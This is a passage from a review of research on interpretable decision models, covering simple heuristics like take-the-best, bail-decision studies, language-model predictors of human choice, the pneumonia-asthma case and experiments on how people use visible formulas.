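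In a computer simulation, take-the-best was at least as accurate as multiple regression and several other methods that combine all the cues. This shows that a simple rule can work well, but not that people use it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein said they were assuming for the time being that people do. The strongest evidence they cited was for the recognition step, which had correctly predicted about 90% to 100% of individual participants' choices.

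That step also implies, oddly, that people can do better when they recognize fewer cities. Suppose that a recognized city is larger than an unrecognized one 80% of the time, and that people know nothing about the cities beyond which ones they recognize. Someone who recognizes half the cities can use recognition in about half the pairs and must guess in the rest, which gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% correct. Someone who recognizes every city must guess every time and will get only 50%. American students did do slightly better on German cities than on American ones. But this doesn't show whether people who recognize both cities stop at the first useful cue.

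### Fast-and-frugal trees

Doctors and judges usually have to classify a single case rather than compare two. For this task, Gigerenzer's group describes fast-and-frugal trees, in which every question has at least one answer that ends the process. Gigerenzer and Todd's *Fast and Frugal Heuristics* opens with a doctor who must quickly decide whether a heart attack patient is at high risk. The statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues used hospital data to build a tree that does this with three questions. A patient with very low blood pressure is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient aged 62 or under is at low risk, and an older patient is at high risk only if their heart is beating unusually fast.

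A tree of this kind with n yes-or-no questions has n + 1 endings, so three questions give four endings, while a full tree would have eight. It amounts to a rule list in which each rule has one condition. It therefore cannot express the clinic's policy of referring anyone with at least two of three signs, because no single sign is enough to decide whether to refer.

### Bail decisions by English magistrates

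The bail study that illustrated policy capturing is the first of three in Mandeep Dhami's doctoral thesis, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (2001). The judges in the study were magistrates, who decide most criminal cases in England and are mostly volunteers without legal qualifications. Dhami treated unconditional bail as lenient and both conditional bail and custody as punitive, then fitted a short rule, the Matching Heuristic, to each magistrate. The rule checks a few facts in order and predicts a punitive decision as soon as one of them has a critical value, such as a serious offence. For 61 of the 81 magistrates, the best version checked a single fact.

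She compared it with two linear scores, one with a weight for each fact and one with equal weights.

| | Correct on the 27 cases used for fitting | Correct on 7 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Heuristic | 74.0% | 65.6% |
| Weighted score | 73.6% | 59.3% |
| Equal weights | 69.4% | 63.0% |

The short rule's advantage is small, and always predicting a punitive decision would have been right in about 55% of the cases used for fitting. The weighted score was also a weak comparison. Dhami had too few cases per fact for regression, so she set each weight to the higher of two proportions, such as the share of men or the share of women whom the magistrate had treated punitively. A fact that makes no difference then gets a weight equal to the magistrate's overall rate of punitive decisions, although it should get zero. For one magistrate, the seriousness of the offence got .78, while the defendant's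 age and race got .67 each. Such a score cannot represent someone who looks only at the offence, though an ordinary regression could.

Dhami published the study with her supervisor, Peter Ayton, in 2001. In *Bailing and jailing the unknown way* (2002), the psychologist Arndt Bröder applied their fitting procedure to simulated data and concluded that their inferences from it were not valid.

The magistrates' own accounts matched the rules poorly. Their rankings of the nine facts had an average correlation of only .09 with the fitted rankings. Of the 61 magistrates with one-fact rules, 13 had ranked that fact first, compared with about seven expected by chance. Dhami suggests that magistrates may lack insight into their own policies. But some of the mismatch probably comes from errors in the fitted rules, because a ranking estimated from 27 decisions is unreliable, especially since many magistrates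 answered differently when a case came up twice.

Her second study used real hearings, and she published it in 2003 as *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*. Observers in two courts recorded 159 and 183 bail decisions. In the first court, the short rule asks three questions:

- Did the prosecution oppose bail or ask for conditions?
- Did the previous court impose conditions or custody?
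- Did the police impose conditions or custody?

A yes to any of them predicts a punitive decision. The rule for the second court replaces the prosecution's request with a previous conviction for a similar offence. Dhami repeatedly fitted the rules to half of the cases and tested them on the other half. In the split she chose as typical for each court, the rules correctly predicted 95% and 92% of the new cases and outperformed both linear scores.

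These figures are impressive for three questions, but they are poor evidence that magistrates check facts one at a time and stop at the first decisive one. The first court's rule makes exactly the same decisions as a linear score that gives one point for each yes and has a threshold of 1. Dhami correctly argues in her thesis that a linear model cannot reproduce the step-by-step process, but she recorded only decisions, not the steps that led to them.

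Which facts the magistrates used is more informative. Dhami concluded that they were "passing the buck", because they relied on what the police, the prosecution and earlier courts had decided. She found no significant relation between those earlier decisions and the characteristics of the cases, which counts against the possibility that the magistrates reached the same view independently by weighing the same facts.

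About half the magistrates answered her questionnaire, and none mentioned the police decision as important. They mostly named facts listed in the Bail Act, the law that governs these decisions. In open court they gave reasons in only 20% of cases in one court and 13% in the other, and usually took them from the printed bail form. So a rule that predicts nearly every decision would look quite different from the justification a defendant heard.

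The Matching Heuristic's advantage over weighted models may not extend to other courts. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, compared the two approaches on 639 traffic-court files and could not reproduce it. Their comparison is the fairer one because they let the number of facts vary between models and tried several ways of setting the weights.

### When people use short rules in the laboratory

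Experimenters can choose cases for which the rules predict different choices, which is seldom possible with court records. Bröder's *Assessing the Empirical Validity of the "Take-The-Best" Heuristic* (2000) reports four such experiments with 210 participants. The first ruled out the idea that everyone uses take-the-best. Bröder classified up to 28% of participants as users in the second experiment and 53% in the third. The fourth indicated that people turn to the rule when information costs money.

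Ben Newell and David Shanks also charged for information in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (2003). Participants predicted which of two companies' shares would do better and could buy facts about the companies. They bought less when prices were higher, but many kept buying after they had found a fact that favored one company, whereas take-the-best stops at the first such fact. In two related experiments with Nicola Weston, most participants bought little information, but only a third followed the rule in how they searched, when they stopped and what they chose.

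Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto asked how people come to use one rule or another. In *SSL* (2006), they had participants judge which of two companies was more creditworthy and told them after each decision whether they were right. For some participants take-the-best gave the most accurate answers, and for others a weighted sum did. People gradually moved toward whichever worked better. Rieskamp and Otto's model gives each strategy i an expectancy q(i), and the probability of using it is

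p(i) = q(i) / Σⱼ q(j)

After each decision, the gain or loss is added to the expectancy of the strategy that produced it. Someone who starts with expectancies of 30 for the weighted sum and 10 for take-the-best has a 25% chance of using take-the-best. If she uses it once and earns 10, its expectancy rises to 20 and the chance that she uses it next time rises to 40%. On this account, no single interpretable model describes how a person decides, because her choice of strategy changes with experience.

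Some people may not apply a rule at all. The Brunswik Society's *Clinical Judgement Analysis*, a report of a 2002 meeting, describes experiments by Peter Juslin in which people learned to tell dangerous bugs from harmless ones. They tended to combine features instead of stopping at one. When the feedback showed only whether a bug was dangerous, their answers looked more like comparisons with bugs they remembered.

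### Why similar predictions make the rules hard to tell apart

Researchers often judge a rule by its adherence rate, which *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification* defines as the proportion of choices that agree with the rule's predictions. They then treat the rule with the highest rate as the one that produced the choices. But if take-the-best and a weighted sum agree on 80 of 100 questions, take-the-best scores 80% even for someone who always follows the weighted sum. If the 20 misses are all on questions where several weaker cues oppose the best one, they are systematic, and their pattern is better evidence of the person's rule than the adherence rate is.

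Even with carefully chosen questions, people's choices cannot distinguish take-the-best from every weighted sum. If four yes-or-no cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so the weighted sum always favors the same option as the first cue that differs between the two. An experimenter can use choices to rule out a particular set of weights, such as the validities in the table of cities, but needs other evidence to find out whether someone is adding.

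One way to test which rule people use is to hide the facts behind boxes on a computer screen and record which ones they open. People using take-the-best should compare both options on the best cue, then the next best, and stop at the first difference. Someone who adds up all the facts has to open every box. But a person who adds with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 might also stop early, knowing that the remaining facts cannot change the result.

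Hiding facts in boxes that people must open may also change how they decide. In *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing* (2008), Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch showed people all the facts at once, and within a few seconds many made choices that fitted a weighted sum. People are unlikely to do deliberate arithmetic that quickly. Glöckner has since argued that such choices come from a network process much like the one Holyoak and Simon used to explain shifting opinions in the Quest case.

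Response times support take-the-best more strongly when people decide from memory. In *Sequential Processing of Cues in Memory-Based Multiattribute Decisions* (2007), Bröder and Wolfgang Gaissmaier reanalyzed five experiments with 415 participants and ran a new one with 82. Among people whose choices fitted take-the-best, decisions took longer when the first cue that separated the options was further down their order of cues. A weighted sum uses every cue each time, so it does not directly predict this. It could still produce some slowing, because the two options' totals tend to be closer when the strongest cues are tied. However, people whose choices fitted other strategies showed different timing patterns, which supports the view that some people search one cue at a time.

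### Models learned from large collections of choices

Researchers also began to use machine learning to search for theories. For *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making* (2021), Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices between gambles on almost 10,000 problems, far more than any earlier study. They trained some neural networks to follow the form of a classical theory and left others unconstrained. The unconstrained networks showed how predictable the choices were, and so how much each theory missed. The most successful model between these extremes combined two ways of valuing money with two ways of weighting probabilities. A person can read the curves that describe the values and weights, but a neural network sets the mix for each problem.

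Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues gave up readability altogether in Centaur, the model they described in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025). They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on written records of 160 psychology experiments with over 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized psychological models in nearly every experiment, and it also predicted choices well in some altered tasks.

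Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to improve a readable rule. In their experiment, people picked one of two products after seeing which experts recommended each, and some experts were more reliable than others. Another language model read the data and suggested that people choose the product with more recommendations and consult the best expert only to break a tie, whereas take-the-best would put the best expert first. The researchers compared this rule with Centaur and found choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not, including some in which people had sided with the best expert against the majority. They replaced the strict order with a weighted average of the number of recommendations and the best expert's opinion, and the resulting formula predicted about as well as Centaur.

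Critics objected to the claim that Centaur captures cognition. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* (2025) that the model could recall strings of up to 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu removed the task descriptions and found that Centaur could still predict many choices well. It may partly have learned that people tend to repeat themselves, which is true and useful but explains little about how they understand a task. These objections matter less for the product study, because anyone can test its final formula without trusting Centaur.

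Other researchers search for readable models directly. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues used a language model to write short computer programs that predict the next choice of a person, rat or fruit fly in a game with uncertain rewards. The system fits each program's adjustable numbers to the data, scores its predictions, and has the language model rewrite the best programs. After many rounds, the programs predicted behavior better than the best models scientists had written by hand.

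A reader can inspect such a program line by line and look for familiar ideas, such as a habit of repeating the last choice. But many programs may predict almost equally well, as McTavish and colleagues found with decision trees. Which one ranks first could then depend on small chance differences in the data or the search.

### Predicting, narrating and explaining a choice

Language models can also write a reason for each choice they predict. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers credit these models with explaining decisions when the evidence shows only that they can predict choices and produce convincing rationales. An explanation has to identify something that actually produced or shaped the decision.

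The hardest case for this argument is a model whose reasoning contributes to its predictions. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues trained language models to write out their reasoning before predicting people's choices between gambles, rewarding them for correct predictions. Wang accepts that this is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation added afterward. But the text might help the model predict without describing how the person decided, and it might not even describe the model's own computation.

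Wang asks researchers to specify which feature of a decision they claim to explain, and then to find evidence that a plausible story alone could not provide. If a model attributes a choice to loss aversion, for example, they should test whether the choice changes when the same outcomes no longer look like losses. Someone who has just received $100 might refuse an even chance of winning $120 or losing $100 because she dislikes losses, or because she dislikes risk of any kind. A model that adds "she is loss averse" to every refusal would sound equally convincing in either case. To distinguish the two, researchers can offer her, without the initial $100, a choice between $100 for certain and an even chance of $220 or nothing. The final amounts are the same, but nothing counts as a loss. If she now takes the gamble, loss aversion is the better explanation of her earlier refusal.

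One reply is that it is unfair to demand more of a machine than of people, who also invent reasons for their choices, as the choice blindness experiments showed. Wang answers that psychologists don't accept people's reports without checking them either. Some scientists also think prediction is valuable enough by itself, and Wang agrees, as long as nobody calls it explanation.

Wang wrote about language models, but the same standard applies to a rule with three questions. In the hearings that Dhami observed, the first question in one court's rule was about the prosecution's request, and a reader could easily take that request for the cause of the decisions. In her imaginary cases, where she had varied the request independently of the other facts, her fitted rules relied on it for only 16 of the 81 magistrates.

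## Interpretable machine learning and whether its rules make acceptable reasons, 2001 to 2020

The doctors who helped write MYCIN's rules could at least try to recall their reasons, but rules that a computer finds in patients' records have no author to explain them. Doctors were reluctant to use some of these rules even though they were short, accurate and easy to read. One cause, which Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001) studied in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, was that the rules sometimes treated a test result as evidence for the opposite of what medical knowledge says it indicates. They had a computer learn rules for dementia screening and for assessing the risk of intellectual disability. On average, experts were more willing to use the rules when the computer was prevented from making this kind of reversal, and these rules were at least as accurate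 as those learned without this restriction.

### Wrong answers as signs of health

An earlier paper on the dementia data, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, gives the details. Doctors screen for dementia with questions about such things as the date, and with a name and address that the patient has to remember. They add up the errors and compare the total with a threshold, so the usual procedure is a linear score. A program called FOCL instead learned this rule list from 300 patients' records:

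1. If the patient has more than 5 years of education, does not know the date and does not know the name of a nearby street, the patient is normal.
2. Otherwise, if the patient needed more than 2 repetitions to recite the address and is over 86, the patient is normal.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has more than 9 years of education and made fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address, the patient is normal.
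4. Otherwise, the patient is impaired.

If a 70-year-old woman with 8 years of education knows neither the date nor the street, the first rule classifies her as normal. If she knew the date but not the street, none of the first three rules would apply, and the list would classify her as impaired.

FOCL builds each rule by choosing the test that best separates the two groups, then adding more tests to exclude patients from the wrong group. Each added test is chosen using fewer patients, so it is more likely to reflect a chance pattern. Several tests may also separate the patients about equally well, and FOCL's selection method does not favor the one that makes medical sense.

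To set a monotonicity constraint, a user declares for each fact whether a higher value can only raise or only lower the likelihood of impairment, and FOCL discards any test that contradicts this. A rule for normal patients can therefore require the number of errors to be below some limit, but never above a limit. If every test in the list obeys the constraint, an extra error can never change a patient from impaired to normal.

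The constraint did not reduce accuracy, which was 90.7% with it and 90.6% without it. An unconstrained list had an average of 4.65 tests, of which 2.13 used a fact in the wrong direction. When Pazzani and colleagues reversed all the constraints, accuracy fell only to 88.1%. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a rule uses its facts sensibly.

Two neurologists then rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to follow 16 lists of each kind.

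| | Average rating without the constraint | Average rating with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist 1 | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist 2 | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The first neurologist had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aims, so the second neurologist's ratings are better evidence. They also rose, but only to 2.38 out of 10, which is still low. The third rule in one of the constrained lists may help explain why. It classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, which would include a retired professor who cannot recall the address or say the months backward. The constraint allows this rule because it requires only that more education count toward a normal classification, not that education be a sufficient reason by itself.

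The constraint preserves the part of expert knowledge that Dawes thought mattered most in a linear formula, which is whether each fact raises or lowers the prediction. It doesn't capture how doctors combine the facts. A neurologist could agree with the direction of every fact in a list and still make her own diagnoses quite differently.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A real pattern in the records can lead a model to count a fact in the wrong direction. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One program learned the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

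In those records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors usually admitted them directly to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Some invented figures show why the rule is dangerous. Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die under intensive care, 30% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, 30% of the patients with asthma die. The prediction is correct for patients who receive intensive care, but the hospital uses it to decide who should receive that care.

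The most accurate models in the 1990s project were neural networks. On one set of records they had an AUC of .86, compared with .77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) The researchers still decided against using the networks on patients. They could have corrected them for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what other such patterns the networks had learned. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing the weight.

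Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model, using records of 14,199 patients. The model has a term for each of 46 facts and 10 terms for pairs of facts. Its AUC was .857, slightly better than .846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and .843 for logistic regression. The model showed the same pattern for asthma, and similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a later talk on this work, the earlier program had produced no rule about chest pain, so nobody had known to look for that pattern.

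An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed this problem. The patients in the test set had received the same kind of care as those in the training set, so linking asthma to survival would have improved the model's score. People found the problem because they could read the model and already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

The model could not show why asthma was linked to lower risk. Its asthma term would look the same whether intensive care saved these patients, they came to hospital earlier, or asthma somehow protected them. For chest pain and chronic lung disease, Caruana and colleagues only suspect that patients received earlier and more aggressive care. The model also shows small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. The researchers suggest that the first may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second may reflect how doctors treat very old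 patients or may be a model error. They warn against interpreting the curves as showing causes, because adding or removing a fact and retraining would change the curves for other facts that correlate with it.

Repairing the model also requires knowledge from outside it. An expert can delete the asthma term, so that asthma has no effect on the predicted risk, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The expert cannot learn from the records how far to raise it. Finding out directly would mean sending some of these patients home to see how many died, which Caruana points out would be unethical.

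A monotonicity constraint would have excluded the asthma pattern, but only if someone had specified beforehand that asthma cannot lower risk. Some variables, such as heart rate, can't be constrained this way because both very low and very high values are dangerous. A constraint can also remove a true pattern that looks wrong. Among the pneumonia patients with cancer, the model gives the youngest the highest risk, probably because some had childhood cancers that doctors had not been able to cure. Requiring risk to rise with age would have hidden this pattern.

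Caruana (2022) later argued, in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that whether such a model is correct depends on its use. He calls the original pneumonia model a good one for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what usually happens to patients with asthma under existing care, so their lower death rate is a good reason for an insurer's decision, but it is a very bad reason for sending one of them home.

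### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two agree on 90% of a hospital's patients, the explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, and a doctor who sees only the explanation cannot tell which one. If they always agreed, the hospital could use the explanation instead of the black box. An interpretable model avoids this problem because the formula that staff read is the one that makes the prediction.

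This would matter less if interpretable models were much less accurate than black boxes, but Rudin argues that they generally are not, at least for records with meaningful facts such as age and blood pressure. Many models often predict such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends always trying to build an interpretable model as accurate as the black box for high-stakes decisions, and says that most people never try. Researchers developed machine learning largely for tasks such as recognizing handwriting and placing advertisements, where a single mistake does little harm.

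The results of Caruana and colleagues support Rudin on accuracy. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, their additive model had an AUC of .7833, against .7835 for the best black box they tried. But their model had over 4,000 terms, and they could examine it only a few patients at a time. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) share Rudin's low opinion of after-the-fact explanations, but they argue that interpretable models will sometimes be less accurate, in medicine as elsewhere, and that lawmakers should face this openly.

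Rudin thinks the definition of interpretability has to vary by field. In some fields, a model may also need to be consistent with what experts already know, such as the laws of physics or whether a fact should count for or against a prediction. A sum of points may suit a doctor at a bedside but would be little use to someone examining an X-ray. By this standard, the first dementia list was less interpretable to a neurologist than its plain wording suggests.

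Such a model has to be consistent with what is known about diseases or physics, but not with how a doctor's mind works. Rudin's case does not require that. She claims that an interpretable model shows what it computes and that people can therefore check it, which could be true even of a model that no person would think of using. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* states that interpretable models "provide the reasoning process for each prediction", referring to the model's own process.

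Rudin does claim a resemblance in some of her other work. She, Chaofan Chen and others built a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of stored examples. In 2019 they described this as similar to how ornithologists would explain an identification to other people. This claim is about the kind of reasons experts give, so it could hold even if experts recognize most birds at a glance.

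A model can also meet Rudin's standard without settling whether its rules are acceptable reasons. In 2018 Elaine Angelino, Rudin and colleagues published a rule list learned from arrest records in Florida. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years in any of these cases:

- He is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses.
- The defendant has more than three prior offenses.

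Anyone can apply this list and check a prediction in seconds. A 19-year-old defendant with a clean record can also see that he would have got a different prediction if he were a woman, which he might never have learned from a black box. He can then object that his sex is no reason to keep him in jail. Pointing to the list's accuracy does not answer that objection, and the list contains nothing else that could answer it.

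### Whether people find shorter rules more plausible

Researchers who build rule learners usually try to keep the rules short, partly because they assume that people prefer short ones. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) tested this assumption in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. They distinguish three qualities that are often all called "interpretable". A rule is comprehensible if people can apply it to new cases without mistakes, justifiable if it agrees with what they already know, and plausible if they are likely to accept it.

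In five online experiments, 390 participants made nearly 3,000 judgments. In the first experiment, they saw pairs of rules that a computer had learned and said which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the long rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. The two rules in a pair generally covered a similar number of cases, and participants did not see how accurate either was.

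The table gives the rank correlation between a rule's extra length and people's preference for it. If people preferred short rules, this correlation would be negative.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs of rules | First experiment | After a test on the meaning of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | .05 | not reported |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | .20 | −.03 |
| Movie ratings | 32 | −.01 | not reported |
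| Mushrooms | 10 | .37 | .28 |

Participants showed no preference for short rules on any subject, and on two subjects they preferred long ones. The strongest result comes from only ten pairs of mushroom rules, so it may depend on which mushrooms and features those pairs included.

Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for long rules with the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about social justice. They found that 85% of people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be correct, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. One explanation is representativeness, the habit of judging probability by how well something fits a stereotype. A long rule describing a poisonous mushroom may likewise seem more convincing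 because it gives a fuller picture of one.

Preferring a longer rule is not a fallacy in itself, which weakens the comparison with the Linda problem. The extra detail about Linda is part of the claim people have to judge, so adding it cannot make the claim more probable. The extra conditions in a rule are part of the evidence, and more evidence can make a conclusion more probable. For example, a mushroom with a foul smell and a white veil may well be more likely to be poisonous than one known only to smell foul.

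Another possibility is that people misread "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes anyone who is either, and a reader who understands a rule this way will think that each extra condition makes it cover more cases. In the second experiment, participants first had to pass questions that checked for this mistake. The preference for long rules then disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms. However, the share of people excluded for failing the opening quiz rose from 11% to 31% for the city rules and from 13% to 44% for the mushroom rules, so the remaining participants may have been more careful in general.

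In the third experiment, participants saw how well each rule had performed. Under one rule, English-language films are rated bad, which was true of 518 out of 995 films, or 52%. A longer rule added the condition that the film came out in 2010, and was right for 29 out of 55, or 53%. With so few films, the second percentage could easily be off by 13 points in either direction, and the first by only about 3. Participants nevertheless tended to prefer rules with higher percentages (a correlation of .24) and ignored the number of films behind them. Psychologists call this insensitivity to sample size. Longer rules usually fit fewer cases, so this habit would favor them even when their percentages are less reliable.

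In the fourth experiment, other participants rated how relevant each condition seemed. People tended to prefer the rule that contained the condition rated most relevant, except for traffic accidents, and the remaining conditions mattered less. The fifth experiment tested whether people prefer rules that mention things they recognize. It used links between Wikipedia articles to measure how well known each thing is, and found no clear effect.

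Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted the participants' intuitions, so they deliberately had them all judge topics they knew little about. Experts may react differently, but some evidence suggests that they too can find a rule too short. Kononenko reported in 1993 that medical experts rejected the rules in a learned decision tree for this reason. They preferred a method that listed the weight of every fact for and against a diagnosis, much as a linear score does.

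Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, extended the list to twenty biases that might affect how people read rules. They ran no new experiments. They recommended some remedies from psychology, such as writing "80 out of 100 films" instead of "80%", and noted that someone who finds a rule plausible may have misunderstood it.

Designers can also make rules more plausible. Paulheim had found earlier that many people trust a rule more if its conditions seem to belong together. For example, being a European capital of culture with many book publishers sounded like a better sign of a city's high quality of life than being one where people had founded many airlines. In 2014 Gabriel, Paulheim and Janssen modified a rule learner to prefer conditions related in meaning, with no significant loss of accuracy. Pazzani and colleagues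 had done much the same with medical directions. When thousands of rules fit the data about equally well, it is sensible to choose the one that people find most natural, but its naturalness then results from that choice and isn't evidence that the data supported it over the others.

### Why the rule is what it is

A reader who accepts a rule because it sounds right is using intuition to supply a reason that is not in the model. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas centered their criticism of interpretable models on this point in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They call a model inscrutable if people cannot follow its rules even when they can inspect them, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why the facts they use should be related to the outcome. Simplifying a model can solve the first problem without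 solving the second.

Laws that require explanations mostly address the first. American credit law, for example, requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. Suppose a lender's model subtracts points from people who apply between midnight and 5 a.m. The lender could truthfully give an applicant this reason, and she would understand it. But she still could not tell whether people who apply at night really repay less often, or whether the rule mainly penalizes nurses and cleaners who work night shifts. Clancey's students were in a similar position with the tetracycline rule, except that in her case no expert knows the missing reason.

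Intuition works well for obvious cases. Most people can see that asthma is a bad reason to send a patient home and that a high fever is a good reason to keep her in. But one reason for using machine learning is to find patterns that nobody would have guessed. Selbst and Barocas describe these as "not obviously right or wrong, but simply strange", and intuition gives no basis for judging them. A reader who trusts it anyway will reject some true patterns because they are unfamiliar and accept some false ones because an explanation comes easily to mind.

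They therefore want developers to document how they made a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. In the pneumonia case, readers could have learned from such a record at the start that the patients had already received whatever care their doctors thought they needed. They could also have learned that a heart rate of 0, recorded for 91% of patients, meant that nobody had measured it or that it was assumed to be normal. Caruana and colleagues worked out what the zeros meant only after the model produced an odd-looking curve.

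Swartout's XPLAIN also recorded where its rules came from, but it traced them to medical facts and principles. A developer's notes trace a model to a dataset and the developer's choices about it. The notes can show that the developers were careful, which Selbst and Barocas think is sometimes enough to justify a model. But care does not make a strange pattern true, and the people who write the notes have an interest in how the model looks.

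### The charge of a double standard

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of automated decisions may be demanding more of machines than they do of people. When a judge explains a ruling, she refers to the evidence, the law and her aims. A higher court can review those reasons, and nobody asks how her brain arrived at them. They reasoned that if such an explanation is good enough from a judge, an algorithm should not have to reveal its inner workings in more detail than she does.

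Evidence that people often misreport the causes of their own decisions strengthens this objection. A published linear score reveals far more about a decision than a loan officer's statement that an applicant did not seem reliable. Anyone who rejects the score because it doesn't reveal its full history should explain why they trust the officer.

But the comparison can also support asking more of people. Dhami's magistrates seldom gave reasons in open court. A defendant might fairly object to this, and it is not shown to be a good standard just because courts tolerate it.

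The objection has more force against some demands than others. It works against those who want to see every step of a model's computation, since no person could provide the equivalent. It is weaker against Selbst and Barocas, who ask for a defense of the rule itself, because people who make rules for others regularly have to provide one. Officials answer public comments on proposed regulations, and judges write opinions that later courts can reject. Zerilli's later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, concentrates on explanations meant to justify automated decisions, on the ground that most research on explainable AI aims to let people assess whether a decision is justified.

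A model that a hospital applies to every patient is more like a written policy than one doctor's judgment. If the hospital's managers proposed sending pneumonia patients with asthma home, the staff would ask them to defend the policy. Replying that such patients had seldom died would not be enough, because doctors would point out that those patients had all been in intensive care.

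## Experiments on how people use interpretable models, 2018 to 2026

Advocates of interpretable models generally expect that people who can read a model's formula will be able to predict its output, follow it when it is right and catch its mistakes. For example, the hospital's staff would have to notice the rule for sending asthma patients home before they could object to it. These are claims about how people behave, and few researchers had tested them until about 2018.

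### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) report four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighborhood with help from a linear formula. Participants knew eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bedrooms. Some had a formula that used all eight facts, and others had one that used only two, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Within each group, some people saw the formula's weights and others saw only its predictions. The two formulas gave the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

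In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-fact formula guessed its predictions best, but people who saw all eight weights guessed worst, below those who saw no weights.

People who saw a simple formula followed its predictions no more closely than people with a hidden eight-fact formula followed theirs. This made their estimates less accurate on ordinary apartments, where the model's predictions were better than the participants' own estimates. People who saw the simple formula said they were slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not appear in the second experiment.

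The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the formula's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the formula added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who could not, although the weights showed why it was too high. The second experiment divided all prices by ten, to resemble those in the rest of the country, and had the same result.

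Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two causes. The numbers on the screen may have drawn attention away from the odd apartment, and people who had just worked out the model's high figure may have stayed close to it. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there would be a model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved toward its prediction m, from a first estimate u₁ to a final estimate u₂:

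weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight of advice was no higher for the simple, visible formula than for the hidden formula that used eight facts. This time, people who saw the weights in the formula corrected its mistakes as well as anyone else.

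The fourth experiment left out the step of guessing the model's prediction, so participants had no earlier guess to anchor on. Those who saw the weights still corrected the model's predictions less. When a message in red warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference essentially disappeared. This is consistent with the weights having distracted people, but the message also showed everyone where to look, so it might have closed the gap whatever the cause.

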